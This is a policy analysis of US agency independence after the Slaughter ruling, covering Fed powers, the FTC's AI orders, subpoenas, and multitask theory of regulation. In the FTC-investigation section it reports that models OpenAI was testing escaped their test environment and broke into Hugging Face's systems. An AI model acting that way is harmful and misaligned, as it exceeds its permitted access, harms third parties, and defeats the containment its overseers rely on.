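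Justices Sonia Sotomayor, Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson joined the majority in *Cook* and dissented in *Slaughter*, so they would probably vote to uphold all three laws. Each law would then need two more votes. Roberts and Kavanaugh signed footnote 6. Barrett, Samuel Alito and Neil Gorsuch have not said whether even the Fed's present protection is constitutional, and Thomas thinks it is unconstitutional.

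**Examining how banks use AI.** In 1913 Congress gave the Fed's board power to examine banks' books. Examiners can already ask about a bank's AI systems, so the law would change their priorities more than their powers. A challenger would have to challenge bank supervision itself, so one can be fairly confident that the law would survive. The remaining doubt comes from Barrett's question, which applies to all of the Fed's supervision, not just its supervision of AI.

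**Examining AI developers as suppliers.** Much would depend on what examiners could ask. They might check only the service a developer sells to banks, including whether the model stays available, how the developer protects customers' data, and how quickly it fixes security flaws. The Fed would then be examining work that a bank had hired an outside company to do. If it already had authority over other companies that do such work, its lawyers could describe this as an existing power applied to a new kind of supplier.

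A law that let examiners inspect how a developer trains its models, or order changes that affected all its customers, most of which are not banks, would go much further. The limited version probably has a slightly better than even chance of being upheld, and the broad version a lower one, but the justices have given too little guidance for anyone to be confident about either. The British Parliament did not face this problem when it created its regime for critical suppliers in 2023, because British courts cannot strike down its laws.

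To justify licensing frontier models, the Fed's lawyers would have to argue that a dangerous model could help hackers stop payments, that a payments crisis could damage the economy, and that the Fed would then have to change interest rates. The same reasoning would let the Fed license power stations and telephone networks. This is the kind of power footnote 6 seems to describe, and under *Slaughter*, requiring a private company to have a license is plainly a use of executive power. It is fairly safe to predict that the Court would not let protected governors run such a system, but much harder to predict what it would do to their protection.

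Licensing could also harm the Fed before any court ruled on the law. A president who disliked a licensing decision could fire a governor and argue that for-cause protection did not cover licensing. Cook's case was at the Supreme Court for more than 280 days before the Court issued even a preliminary ruling. Congress could avoid this problem by giving licensing authority to officials the president can fire at will, but then they would not be independent.

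### Reading AI into old statutes

An agency can apply existing laws instead of waiting for Congress. The Fed did this with climate risk, relying on "financial stability", which slides published by the Hoover Institution (2024) call "much woolier" than monetary policy. Two earlier Supreme Court rulings make it harder to do the same with AI.

*West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) concerned the Environmental Protection Agency's power to limit carbon emissions from power plants. The Supreme Court held that an agency claiming an "extraordinary" power must point to clear authorization from Congress. Under this rule, known as the major questions doctrine, general words in an old statute may authorize ordinary decisions but not one that would transform an industry.

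Under *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges must decide for themselves what an unclear statute means. For the previous forty years, they had accepted an agency's reasonable reading. Congress can still give an agency discretion, for example by telling it to define a term, but the court decides where that discretion ends. The majority applied the same rule to Trump in *Cook*, when it refused to let him alone decide what counted as "cause".

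If the FTC sued a company for selling an AI tool by lying about what it could do, neither *Loper Bright* nor *West Virginia* would be an obstacle. The FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive" practices, and a lie told to customers is deceptive whatever the product. If the FTC instead declared it "unfair" to release any frontier model without its approval, a judge would decide under *Loper Bright* whether "unfair" can mean this, and would not have to accept the commission's view. Under *West Virginia*, the judge would also look for clear authorization from Congress, and the FTC Act does not mention AI models.

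A rule requiring developers to test their models for particular dangers would fall in between. The FTC could defend it more easily with evidence that untested models had harmed consumers, since preventing such harm is its traditional job. The rule would be harder to defend if the harm were a future catastrophe. So the two rulings leave existing agencies considerable freedom to regulate fraud, privacy and faulty products, but much less to regulate the dangers specific to frontier AI.

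These limits add to the Fed's problem with footnote 6. If the Fed uses an old law to regulate AI developers, a judge may find that Congress never gave it that power. If Congress then grants the power explicitly, the governors' protection from removal comes into question. Other agencies face only the first difficulty, because *Slaughter* has already taken away their protection.

### Gorsuch's doubt about broad powers

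Gorsuch agreed with the result in *Slaughter* but worried about its consequences in a separate opinion that no other justice joined. He asked whether Congress would have given independent agencies such broad powers to make rules, enforce laws and judge disputes if it had known that presidents would come to control them. He gave three recent examples of how freely these agencies act. In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, required companies to disclose climate information, and the FTC tried to ban nearly all agreements that stop workers from joining a competitor. In 2025 the head of the communications regulator hinted at action against broadcasters over a late-night comedian's remarks.

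The president now controls all of these powers. Agencies can still judge cases in-house, Gorsuch wrote, "but now the house is white". He also thought the powers are more dangerous together than apart. A company out of favor with the White House might survive one investigation, but it could then face a hostile rule from a second agency, an in-house case at a third and a prosecution for a new regulatory crime. An AI developer would be similarly exposed, since its business touches consumer protection, communications, financial markets and employment.

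Congress will find it hard to take back powers it gives an agency to regulate AI. It can delegate a power by simple majorities in both chambers if the president signs the bill. But a later president who wants to keep the power can veto its repeal, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. If Congress told an agency to take "reasonable measures" against dangerous AI, every later president would inherit that broad authority.

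Gorsuch admits that Congress might have delegated just as much without independence, because it has also given sweeping powers to agencies whose heads never had protection from removal. His doubt is therefore a guess about what past lawmakers would have done, though a plausible one. Sotomayor shares his doubt, arguing that Congress tied many of these powers to independence from the start, and she accuses the Court of a "bait and switch".

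Gorsuch and Kagan disagree about the remedy. Gorsuch wants judges to enforce the limits on delegation much more strictly, including the major questions doctrine. Kagan objected in *West Virginia* that this doctrine prevents expert agencies from doing important work. Gorsuch replies that her objection belongs to "a bygone era", because experts protected from the president no longer run these agencies. He also points to a 2026 rule that removes job protections from tens of thousands more federal posts.

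His reply is strong against people who defend broad delegation because agencies are independent, but weaker against those who defend it because technology changes quickly. An agency's engineers may still know more about AI than members of Congress or judges, even if a president can fire their boss. Stricter limits would stop a president from misusing a vague AI law, but would also stop an agency from acting on a danger Congress had not foreseen.

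### Is presidential control a form of accountability?

Roberts argues that voters cannot remove commissioners who misuse their power, and may not know who is responsible. If officials answer to the president, he says, voters know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". He also denies that independent agencies were ever free of politics, and thinks agencies that escape the president's control often end up more dependent on Congress.

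Sotomayor accepted that accountability matters, but argued that the Constitution also values stability and impartial administration. Congress and more than a dozen presidents had worked out a balance between these aims. Presidents already chose the FTC's chair, influenced its budget and could dismiss a commissioner for neglecting the job, and the agency's priorities changed from one administration to the next. For-cause protection made it harder for a president to use the agency against enemies or to favor friends.

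Removal at will also weakens safeguards that the justices left in place. No more than three of the FTC's five commissioners may belong to one party, but Trump's dismissals left no Democrats. Commissioners serve long, staggered terms, but these offer little protection if a president can end them early.

The two arguments suit different decisions. Deciding how strict the government should be with AI developers means weighing safety, growth and other values. Paul Tucker's conditions for delegation would leave that decision to elected politicians, and Roberts's argument is persuasive here. It is much less persuasive about whether the FTC should investigate one developer but not its rival. Elections provide little accountability in individual cases, because few people would choose a president over one investigation and the public may never learn of one that officials quietly dropped.

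Sotomayor's position also has a weakness. The same five commissioners set the FTC's policy and decided its cases, so a law that protected their impartiality also protected their political choices. A commissioner could keep pursuing a policy that voters had just rejected.

An agency can also act independently without for-cause protection. Gorsuch notes that the SEC generally did so, although no statute gave its members that protection. A president could likewise leave the FTC alone when it investigates an AI company. But since *Slaughter* that has been the president's choice, and a commissioner fired for pursuing a company the president wanted to protect can no longer rely on the for-cause rule to get her job back.

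## What has presidential control done to the Federal Trade Commission's AI work?

Presidential control of the FTC began in practice in March 2025, when Trump fired its two Democratic commissioners. The Supreme Court ruled fifteen months later that he could. The commission had already brought AI cases under its old majority, so its work before and after the firings can be compared.

### What Section 5 forbids

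The FTC has no AI statute. It relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices, and it applies separate tests for unfairness and deception.

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The commission does not have to find anyone who was fooled, as the advocacy group Free Press (2026) notes. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid, and its benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury. A company that advertises an untested chatbot as a substitute for a doctor therefore risks a deception charge even if no patient is harmed. A company that makes no false claims but lets its chatbot leak patients' records risks an unfairness charge.

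In September 2024 the FTC announced actions against five companies under the name Operation AI Comply. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*, three of the five cases involved deceptive business opportunities, an old kind of case with AI added to the sales pitch.

The case against Rytr was more adventurous. Rytr sold an AI writing assistant whose features included drafting customer reviews, and some users had generated hundreds or thousands of them. The FTC accused Rytr of giving people the means to deceive others, and of unfairly offering a service that produced reviews without regard for accuracy. Rytr settled and accepted a ban on selling any review-writing service. Two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented. The order became final in December 2024, and Trump made Ferguson chair the next month.

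### The Rytr reversal

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The first result came on December 22, when the commission canceled the Rytr order (Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*). By then only two of the commission's five seats were filled, both by Republicans (Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr*, 2025).

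FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* gives two reasons, the first being that Rytr had not broken the law. Courts and the commission have held companies liable for giving others the means to deceive in at least three situations: when they supply deceptive marketing material, when their product is inherently deceptive, and when they know or should know that a customer will use it to break the law. Rytr's tool had honest uses, and the complaint did not allege that Rytr knew of any misuse, or even that anyone had published the reviews it generated. The unfairness charge failed because the complaint had not shown that consumers were likely to be injured. The order repeats Ferguson's 2024 remark that the commission's theory would also condemn the makers of pencils, typewriters and billboards.

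Ferguson had made this argument before Trump returned to office, so presidential pressure does not explain it. The commission's second reason, however, was that the Rytr order burdened AI innovation "in contravention of" Trump's executive order on AI leadership and the Action Plan. The FTC may reopen a case when the public interest requires it, and here it counted the president's policy as part of the public interest. It did not need to, since there is little reason to keep an order that corrects no violation. In the FTC's announcement, its consumer protection director, Christopher Mufarrige, called the agency "the Trump-Vance FTC".

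The procedure makes such orders easier to loosen than to restore. A company normally gets notice and 30 days to respond before the commission changes an order against it. Rytr waived those rights, as most companies would if the change favored them. A later commission would probably need a new case or Rytr's agreement to restore the ban.

### The executive order and the policy statement

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which is aimed at state AI laws. Congress had already declined to override those laws. In July the Senate had voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI regulation from a bill, and an attempt to put the moratorium in a defense bill also failed. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws, called for draft legislation, and gave the FTC 90 days to publish a policy statement explaining when Section 5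 overrides state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models".

The order singled out Colorado's AI Act, which required companies to guard against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. The FTC missed its March deadline. On May 14 Colorado repealed the act before it took effect and replaced it with a narrower law, according to McDermott's *Colorado narrows its AI law* (2026). Some observers assumed that the FTC would drop the matter.

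On July 1, two days after *Slaughter*, the commission voted 2–0 to publish a proposed statement and asked for comments by the end of the month. Ferguson said the comments would help the commission write a final policy that served Trump's aim of American "global dominance" in AI (FTC (2026)).

The legal argument in FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) runs as follows:

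1. AI companies have told customers, openly or by implication, that their systems try to give accurate answers and do what users ask.
2. Customers therefore reasonably expect this.
3. A company that secretly steers its system toward some other goal, such as an ideological one, misleads them and breaks Section 5.
4. Wanting to comply with a state law is no defense.
5. A state law that forces a company to deceive its customers conflicts with Section 5, and federal law prevails.

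Ordinary errors, or "hallucinations", do not count as deception unless a company misrepresents how often they happen. A company can also avoid liability by disclosing what it does, but a line buried in the terms of service may not be enough.

Suppose a company sells banks an AI system that scores loan applicants, and a state law makes the company liable if the scores disadvantage one racial group. The company adjusts the system to narrow the gap. If it still advertises the system as the most accurate available, it is liable under the FTC's theory for deceiving the banks. If it tells the banks about the adjustment, it has deceived no one and has obeyed both laws.

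### The objections

The loan example shows the weakness in the fifth step. Congress can expressly override state law, but the FTC accepts that its Act contains no clause doing so. Federal law can also override state law by implication, either because no one could obey both laws or because the state law is an obstacle to what Congress wanted. Disclosure makes it possible to obey both, so only the obstacle argument is left. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026), by a former adviser to the previous FTC chair, Lina Khan, points out that later cases have narrowed that argument considerably. Ferguson himself called obstacle preemption "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general.

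The FTC could reply that a state law can be an obstacle to federal law without requiring deception. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) sets out the argument that laws like Colorado's pressure developers to alter outputs in ways that are hard to disclose fully. That is possible, but it would justify overriding only the parts of a state law that make disclosure impractical.

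A policy statement is also nonbinding, so it can explain which state laws the FTC Act already overrides but cannot add to them, according to IAPP's *Can the FTC preempt state AI laws*. A formal rule would carry more weight, and the federal appeals court in Washington once upheld an FTC rule that displaced state law only where the two directly conflicted. But writing such a rule takes about seven years. Since *Loper Bright*, judges also do not have to accept the commission's reading of Section 5. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, had already concluded in February that the FTC's power to override state AI laws is limited (*The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited*, 2026).

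The first step of the argument has problems too. The FTC's earlier AI cases mostly concerned false claims about what products could do, whereas this theory concerns how developers steer a model's outputs, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026). Moriarty disagrees because he thinks the violation is still a false claim about the product, so a company may build a chatbot with any political slant if it discloses the slant. But the FTC infers the claim of neutrality from the nature of AI systems as well as from advertising, so the claim attaches to nearly every general-purpose chatbot by default. The commission refused to reason this way in a case about International Harvester tractors that could spray out hot fuel. It declined to find that selling a product implies a claim that it is safe, because deception would then have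 almost no limits, and it relied on unfairness instead.

The digital rights group EFF (2026) argues that the statement violates the First Amendment by making the commission the judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough. The group also fears "jawboning", in which officials use vague threats to get private companies to change what they publish. The FTC would probably answer that the Constitution does not protect misleading commercial claims. That argument works against a company that lies in its advertising, but is less convincing when the only lie is one the commission has inferred.

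The Consumer Federation of America (2026) accused the commission of exceeding the powers Congress gave it and of damaging its credibility as an independent agency by adopting a political agenda. The privacy group EPIC (2026) argued that obeying a law that protects consumers is not deceptive. *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (Fentonmiller, 2026) points to the precedent of the commission's 1978 attempt to limit television advertising of sugary foods to children, after which Congress cut back the commission's powers. It also complains that the commission's statement does not identify any deceived consumers. The statement's focus on accuracy and ideology had appeared earlier in an executive order on the AI models that federal agencies may buy, which suggests that the idea came from the White House more than from consumers.

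The proposed policy statement has some support. *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment from the Washington think tank FDD, treats the integrity of AI systems as a consumer protection issue because people rely on them for financial, legal and medical help. That is a fair reason for the FTC to police secret steering of these systems, but it has no bearing on whether the FTC can override state law.

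No court had tested the FTC's theory by late July. On April 24, the Justice Department joined a federal lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI against Colorado's original act, according to Stateline and PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law*. But Colorado repealed the act three weeks later. Its replacement is harder to challenge, though the FTC still objects that it might make developers liable for discrimination by their customers.

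The same executive order asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone networks and broadcasting, to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. This would stretch the FCC's legal authority further than the FTC's task would stretch its own. Sharma and Rozenshtein (2024) observed in *Regulatory Approaches to AI Liability* that the FCC might have authority over AI in telecommunications but not in health care or finance, and the models covered by such a standard serve all three. A disclosure rule could well help the public, and it would be simpler for companies than many state rules. But the FCC would have to base it on communications law, and under *Loper Bright* and *West Virginia* a court would look for clear words from Congress. The order also asked the FCC to decide "whether" to adopt a standard,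 while it told the FTC what its statement "must explain", so the FCC had more room to say no.

### The safety investigation

The FTC then took a tougher step. On September 30, 2026, a spokesperson confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others over the safety of their products (Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). The investigation had started before OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On September 29, leading AI companies had signed a White House pledge to police themselves, which largely repeated what they were already doing.

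Ferguson was suspicious of AI companies' calls for safety rules. He accused them of trying to frighten Americans into supporting a regulatory "moat" that would keep out smaller rivals. He also doubted their sincerity because they were seeking antitrust exemptions that would let them agree on limits to AI development (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

On October 14 the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. The subpoenas sought records of security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi (2026), *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The agency confirmed them to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" (Stanciuc (2026), *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI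 safety incidents*). On October 26, the day Anthropic was pitching its stock market listing to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models (Curi (2026), *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

The request for marketing materials suggests a deception case, which is the easier legal route. The FTC could bring one if a company told customers that its safeguards were strong and its own records show otherwise. An unreleased model has no customers to mislead, so the commission would need a harder unfairness case, showing that the model's escape was likely to injure consumers, for example by exposing the data of people who used the systems it broke into. Neither kind of case would let the FTC decide whether a model is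 safe to build.

Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, contrasts Ferguson's position in 2026 with his Rytr dissent, and the two look inconsistent. In 2024 he warned against punishing a developer because others might misuse its tool, but the FTC now holds companies responsible for what their AI agents do. The two can be reconciled, because Rytr's customers would have done any lying themselves, while an agent that breaks into another company's systems during a test belongs to the developer. His dissent over Snapchat's chatbot is harder to reconcile with his 2026 position. He thought the complaint that the FTC had referred to the Justice Department misread Section 5 and violated the First Amendment. The complaint is secret, but around the same time three states accused Snap of calling the chatbot safe for children when it was not, which is close to the kind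 of claim the FTC is now examining.

### Two readings of the record

People who favor elected control can say that the FTC's instructions are now public in the Action Plan and the executive order, and that the Rytr order cites the plan as a reason for its decision. Voters who dislike the result know whom to blame, as Roberts said they should. The executive order resembles the Treasury's remit letters to the Bank of England in this respect, but Parliament gave the Treasury the power to write those letters, whereas Congress never asked the president to set the FTC's policy on state AI laws. The order is democratic in the sense that an elected president signed it, but it gave the FTC a goal that the Senate had just declined to pursue when it rejected a moratorium on enforcing those laws by 99 votes to 1.

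The investigation fits this favorable reading better. The FTC demanded testimony less than four weeks after confirming that it was investigating, at a time of public alarm about AI agents. On the day of the subpoenas, eight state attorneys general, who do not answer to Trump, filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI, accusing it of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety tests (Zweifel-Keegan, in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*). So the FTC had good reasons to act whatever the White House wanted. Even so, the commission also acted on AI when its members had more protection, bringing five cases in one sweep in 2024, and by late October 2026 it was still gathering evidence in its investigation.

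The less favorable reading is that the commission's policy follows the White House. In December 2025, when the administration wanted fewer burdens on AI, the FTC canceled an order. Ten months later, when the administration wanted to look firm, the FTC sent its subpoenas. Ferguson also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, Trump's AI task force, which had just told companies to report and fix security incidents immediately. He is helping to run the president's AI policy while leading an investigation into two of the companies it affects. Since the FTC's approach changed within one presidency, companies may have to prepare for shifts more often than every four years.

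Not all of this can be attributed to the firings, because the commission's priorities already shifted between administrations, as Sotomayor noted. But the firings probably did affect the two votes on AI policy. Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya had supported the Rytr order. If they had kept their seats, the commission would have had two Democrats and two Republicans in December 2025, and a tie would have left the order in place unless Trump had filled the fifth seat first. The same reasoning applies to the policy statement in July. The statement's timing, two days after *Slaughter*, is weaker evidence of presidential influence, because the Democrats had been gone for more than a year and the deadline had passed in March.

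The statement also shows some limits to presidential control, since the president could get the commission to issue it but could not strengthen the legal argument for preemption. Branch (2026), in *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter*, rightly finds that the statement closely follows the administration's AI agenda. But the statement says only that state law gives way "to the extent it conflicts" with federal law, and it spends little time on the preemption argument the president had requested. Moriarty attributes this to a conflict between Ferguson's loyalty to the administration and his record as a lawyer who opposed broad preemption.

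Whether the FTC is treating Anthropic unfairly is harder to judge. The company had warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thinks the demands for testimony appear to confirm this. But OpenAI received a subpoena too, and a spokesperson said, without giving names, that people at other AI companies had received demands to testify. If there were a minority commissioner, she could see the files and say publicly whether the commission was treating the companies alike. Moriarty makes the same point about the Snap case, where an opposing commissioner could have criticized Ferguson's position or vouched for it.

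The loss of dissent may also make later reversals cruder. Congress created the FTC partly because presidents had enforced antitrust law so unevenly that enforcement "appeared and vanished in four-year cycles" (Flaim (2026), in *The Assault on Congress's Anti-Monopoly Solution*). Sharma and Rozenshtein warned in 2024, before *Slaughter*, that AI oversight could swing in the same way. The old commission's policy also swung, but dissents from its minority members gave later majorities a legal argument to use. Ferguson's 2024 dissent became the commission's reasoning in 2025. A Democrat can now write such a dissent only if a president appoints her and keeps her in office.

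A future chair could withdraw the policy statement by a simple vote, or keep it and use it against the companies it was meant to help. Moriarty points out that if an AI product implies a promise of accuracy, it might equally imply that the company will use personal information only for the purpose for which the user provided it, or that its product recommendations serve the user and not an advertiser. Under the FTC's own theory, a company that broke such a promise without a clear disclosure would be deceiving its customers.

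## What happens to an agency's older duties when AI is added?

An FTC lawyer who spends a month on AI subpoenas has a month less for ordinary fraud cases. Any agency that takes on AI work without enough new staff has the same problem, and critics of mission creep expect its older duties to suffer. In economists' standard model of people with several jobs, though, which duties suffer depends less on whether they are old or new than on whether outsiders can measure their results.

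### The multitask model

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employer who pays a worker for several tasks but can measure some of them better than others. In one of their examples, paying teachers according to test scores would give them a reason to neglect curiosity, because tests measure basic skills fairly well and curiosity hardly at all. A legislature that judges an agency by its yearly figures can likewise give it a reason to neglect duties that those figures measure poorly.

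Suppose a regulator has 100 staff and two duties. Some staff settle consumer complaints, which the legislature counts. The others look for dangerous uses of AI before anyone is hurt, and their successes leave almost nothing to count. Each duty's results equal the square root of the number of people working on it, so each added person achieves less than the one before. Senior officials initially give each duty a weight of 1. The legislature then rewards settled complaints with money and praise, which raises the weight on that duty to 2 or 3. Officials get the highest weighted total of results when the ratio of complaint staff to AI staff equals the square of the weight on complaints.

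| Weight on complaints | Complaint staff | AI staff | AI results | Results of both duties, added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 2 | 80 | 20 | 4.5 | 13.4 |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | 3.2 | 12.6 |

A public that values the two duties equally ends up worse off, even though the agency has done more of what the legislature rewarded and nobody in the example is lazy or corrupt.

The legislature cannot solve this by rewarding AI results, because it cannot see them. What it can do is reward complaints less. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage with no bonus can be the best arrangement even when the employer measures one of the tasks perfectly. In that case, their formula for the best reward on the measured task is

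α = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

Here B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks is worth to the employer. C₁₂ is how much harder the unmeasured task becomes as the worker puts more effort into the measured one, and C₂₂ is how much harder it becomes as the worker puts more effort into the unmeasured task itself. If extra effort is worth 1 on either task, the best reward for the measured task is 0.5 when C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5, and zero when the ratio is 1. Errors in measuring that task lower the reward further when the worker dislikes risk.

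If the ratio is negative, each task makes the other easier. Economists call such tasks complements, while substitutes are tasks that compete for effort. With a ratio of −0.5, the best reward rises to 1.5, because rewarding the measured task also encourages the unmeasured one.

The regulator's two duties could be complements if its AI team investigated only the problems that complaint staff brought to it. Suppose AI results equal the square root of the product of complaint staff and AI staff. With 20 people on complaints and 80 on AI, the AI result is 40. If a stronger reward for complaints moves 30 people from AI to complaints, the AI result rises to 50. Moving another 30 brings it back down to 40, so when the number of staff is fixed, moving more people to complaints eventually lowers AI results even if the duties are complements.

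Some AI work overlaps with an agency's older duties, and some adds to them. A bank examiner who asks how a lender's AI system treats applicants is doing an old job and a new one at once. A team that studies whether trading systems might all sell at the same time needs different skills, and the agency has to hire its staff or move them from other work.

### Do real agencies behave this way?

Legislatures have far cruder incentives for agencies than employers have for salespeople. They can hold hostile hearings, change budgets, or add and remove powers, all of which take politicians' time. Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, argues that the model still applies. He predicts that an agency will neglect a goal that is hard to measure and that conflicts with an easily measured one. He expects this even if the agency's officials want exactly what Congress wants, because Congress can't be sure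 that they do and has to judge them by what it sees.

His main case is the US Forest Service. Congress originally told it to protect water supplies and produce timber. A 1960 law added recreation, grazing, wildlife and fish, and a 1976 law added detailed duties to protect soil, scenery and the diversity of species. Timber was easy to count, and cutting it conflicted with most of the other goals. Logging in the national forests nevertheless reached record levels in the 1980s. Biologists had warned in the 1970s that logging threatened the spotted owl, which depends on old forests, but the Service was slow to gather information about the bird. In a 1990 survey, its employees said it concentrated on timber.

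Measurement is only part of the explanation. Biber acknowledges that congressional appropriations committees and President Ronald Reagan also pressed for more timber, so the Forest Service may have been following political orders that contradicted the statutes.

An agency could escape the trap by finding better ways to measure its neglected goals. Biber gives several reasons why agencies often don't:

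- Some measurements cost too much. A researcher in the mid-1980s estimated that tracking the population of one major bird species in one national forest could cost over $1 million a year.
- Public agencies pay less than private firms, so they attract staff with a clear mission, and those staff care most about that mission.
- An agency that acquires a duty late already has a workforce trained for something else.

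The last reason applies directly to AI. An agency of lawyers and accountants will not easily learn to judge a model's behavior, and may instead count what it can, such as how many firms have filed an AI policy. It would then be measuring its AI work by a number that is a poor guide to safety.

Biber's remedies include giving a second agency a say in the first agency's decisions. Some agencies can only comment on another's plans, while US wildlife officials can block projects that might wipe out a species. The power to block projects protects the neglected goal better, but it also leads to more lawsuits and delay.

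### Carrigan's comparison of 144 agencies

Case studies may show only the failures that people remember. Carrigan (2012) therefore compared 144 US federal agencies in *Structured to Fail?*, a dissertation that became a book in 2017. From 2002 to 2008, the White House budget office graded almost every government program on whether it met its goals. Carrigan combined these grades into a score out of 100 for each agency.

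| Type of agency | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 |
| Combines regulation with other work | 38 | 47.9 |

The agencies that combined regulation with other work scored about 9 points lower than the rest. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 2 percent of the time if the two groups were alike. The gap was about 9.5 points after Carrigan controlled for agencies' funding and political leanings, and also when he compared agencies within the same government department. Agencies that mixed different kinds of non-regulatory work usually did no worse than others.

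George W. Bush's administration assigned the grades, and agencies with conservative reputations got higher ones. The difference in reputation between the Department of Labor and the Department of the Interior corresponded to about 11 points, more than the gap Carrigan was studying. He adjusted for this, but the adjustment relies on experts' opinions of each agency. Lawmakers may also tend to combine duties where the work is already difficult, which would lower the scores even if combining duties did no harm.

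Surprisingly, the combined agencies did badly at both kinds of work. Their regulatory programs averaged 49.0 and their other programs 48.2, whereas the multitask model predicts that one duty will gain at the other's expense. The averages could hide opposite problems, with some agencies neglecting regulation and others neglecting everything else. Another explanation, from Carrigan, is that combining duties makes all the work harder. In a government survey, 29 percent of staff at the combined agencies strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with 32 percent at the others. But confusion about goals accounted for only part of the performance gap.

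These figures are a better guide to some AI duties than to others, because Carrigan compared agencies that regulate and also do something else, such as collecting revenue or promoting an industry. A data protection authority that starts to police AI is still only regulating, so it looks much less like Carrigan's 38 than an agency that must also encourage companies to use AI does.

### The US offshore drilling regulator

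The Minerals Management Service (MMS) seemed to be the clearest example of a regulator ruined by conflicting duties. From 1982 this agency of about 1,600 people collected the government's income from oil and gas, leased seabed to drilling companies, and regulated those companies' safety. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig led to a spill of about 4.9 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. A month later the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, announced that he would divide the agency into three. He reasoned, and many commentators agreed, that an agency that earned money from drilling would not regulate it strictly.

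Carrigan found little evidence that collecting revenue had weakened safety regulation. The revenue and drilling divisions worked in different parts of the country, and their staff had different skills and used separate computer systems. The agency's founders had kept them apart because its predecessor had neglected revenue. For most of the agency's history, its worst problems were in revenue collection, and they arose because the divisions were too separate and failed to share data properly. Congress responded by giving the revenue division more money, while the drilling division attracted little criticism.

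The conflict between leasing the seabed and regulating safety was more serious, since the same division did both. The government had combined this work because the two agencies that previously shared it coordinated badly. Carrigan thinks political pressure decided which duty came first. From the mid-1990s, presidents, Congress and much of the public wanted more American oil. The agency began discussing safety management systems with drilling companies in 1991, but the systems became mandatory only after the spill and the agency's breakup.

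Carrigan does not conclude that the MMS regulated well. Offshore spills were at historically low levels until the agency's last year, but he points out that a low spill count is weak evidence of good regulation when disasters are rare and enormous. The same problem applies to judging an AI regulator by the number of accidents.

In a later article, *Clarity or collaboration* (2017), Carrigan used a formal model to show that one agency with competing missions can do better than two separate ones if the underlying tasks need coordination. Splitting an agency can therefore remove the conflict between missions but lose useful coordination. It also doesn't remove political pressure, since voters and politicians who want more oil or faster AI growth can press a new safety agency too. In Policy Perspectives' *Q&A with Dr. Christopher Carrigan on Regulation* (2018), he warned against the urge to reorganize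 an agency after a disaster.

### Britain's Financial Services Authority

Britain reorganized its financial regulation after the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) failed in October 2008 and the government had to put in £45.5 billion. The Financial Services Authority (FSA) had been responsible for both prudential supervision and conduct, meaning how firms treated their customers. The FSA's 2011 report, *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland*, examined the agency's own part in the failure.

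One team supervised both the bank's soundness and its treatment of customers. There had recently been several scandals in Britain over the selling of pensions, mortgages and investments, and the FSA was running a large program called Treating Customers Fairly. The FSA's leaders thought the financial system had become safer, so they gave soundness a lower priority. Between January 2006 and July 2007, one of the 61 major topics the board discussed concerned banks' soundness. So did one of the 110 items in the chief executive's reports to the board, and five of the 229 items reported by the managing director responsible for the big banks. The two items about takeover bids by RBS and Barclays did not discuss whether the bids would make the banks less safe.

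The FSA's shift of attention from bank safety to consumer protection fits the multitask model well. Mistreated customers complain, and a regulator can count complaints, refunds and fines, but a bank that is slowly becoming unsafe looks much like a healthy one until it fails. Bank safety was one of the FSA's most important duties, but scandals had made consumer protection urgent. An established regulator could likewise neglect an important older duty if alarming incidents made AI its most visible job.

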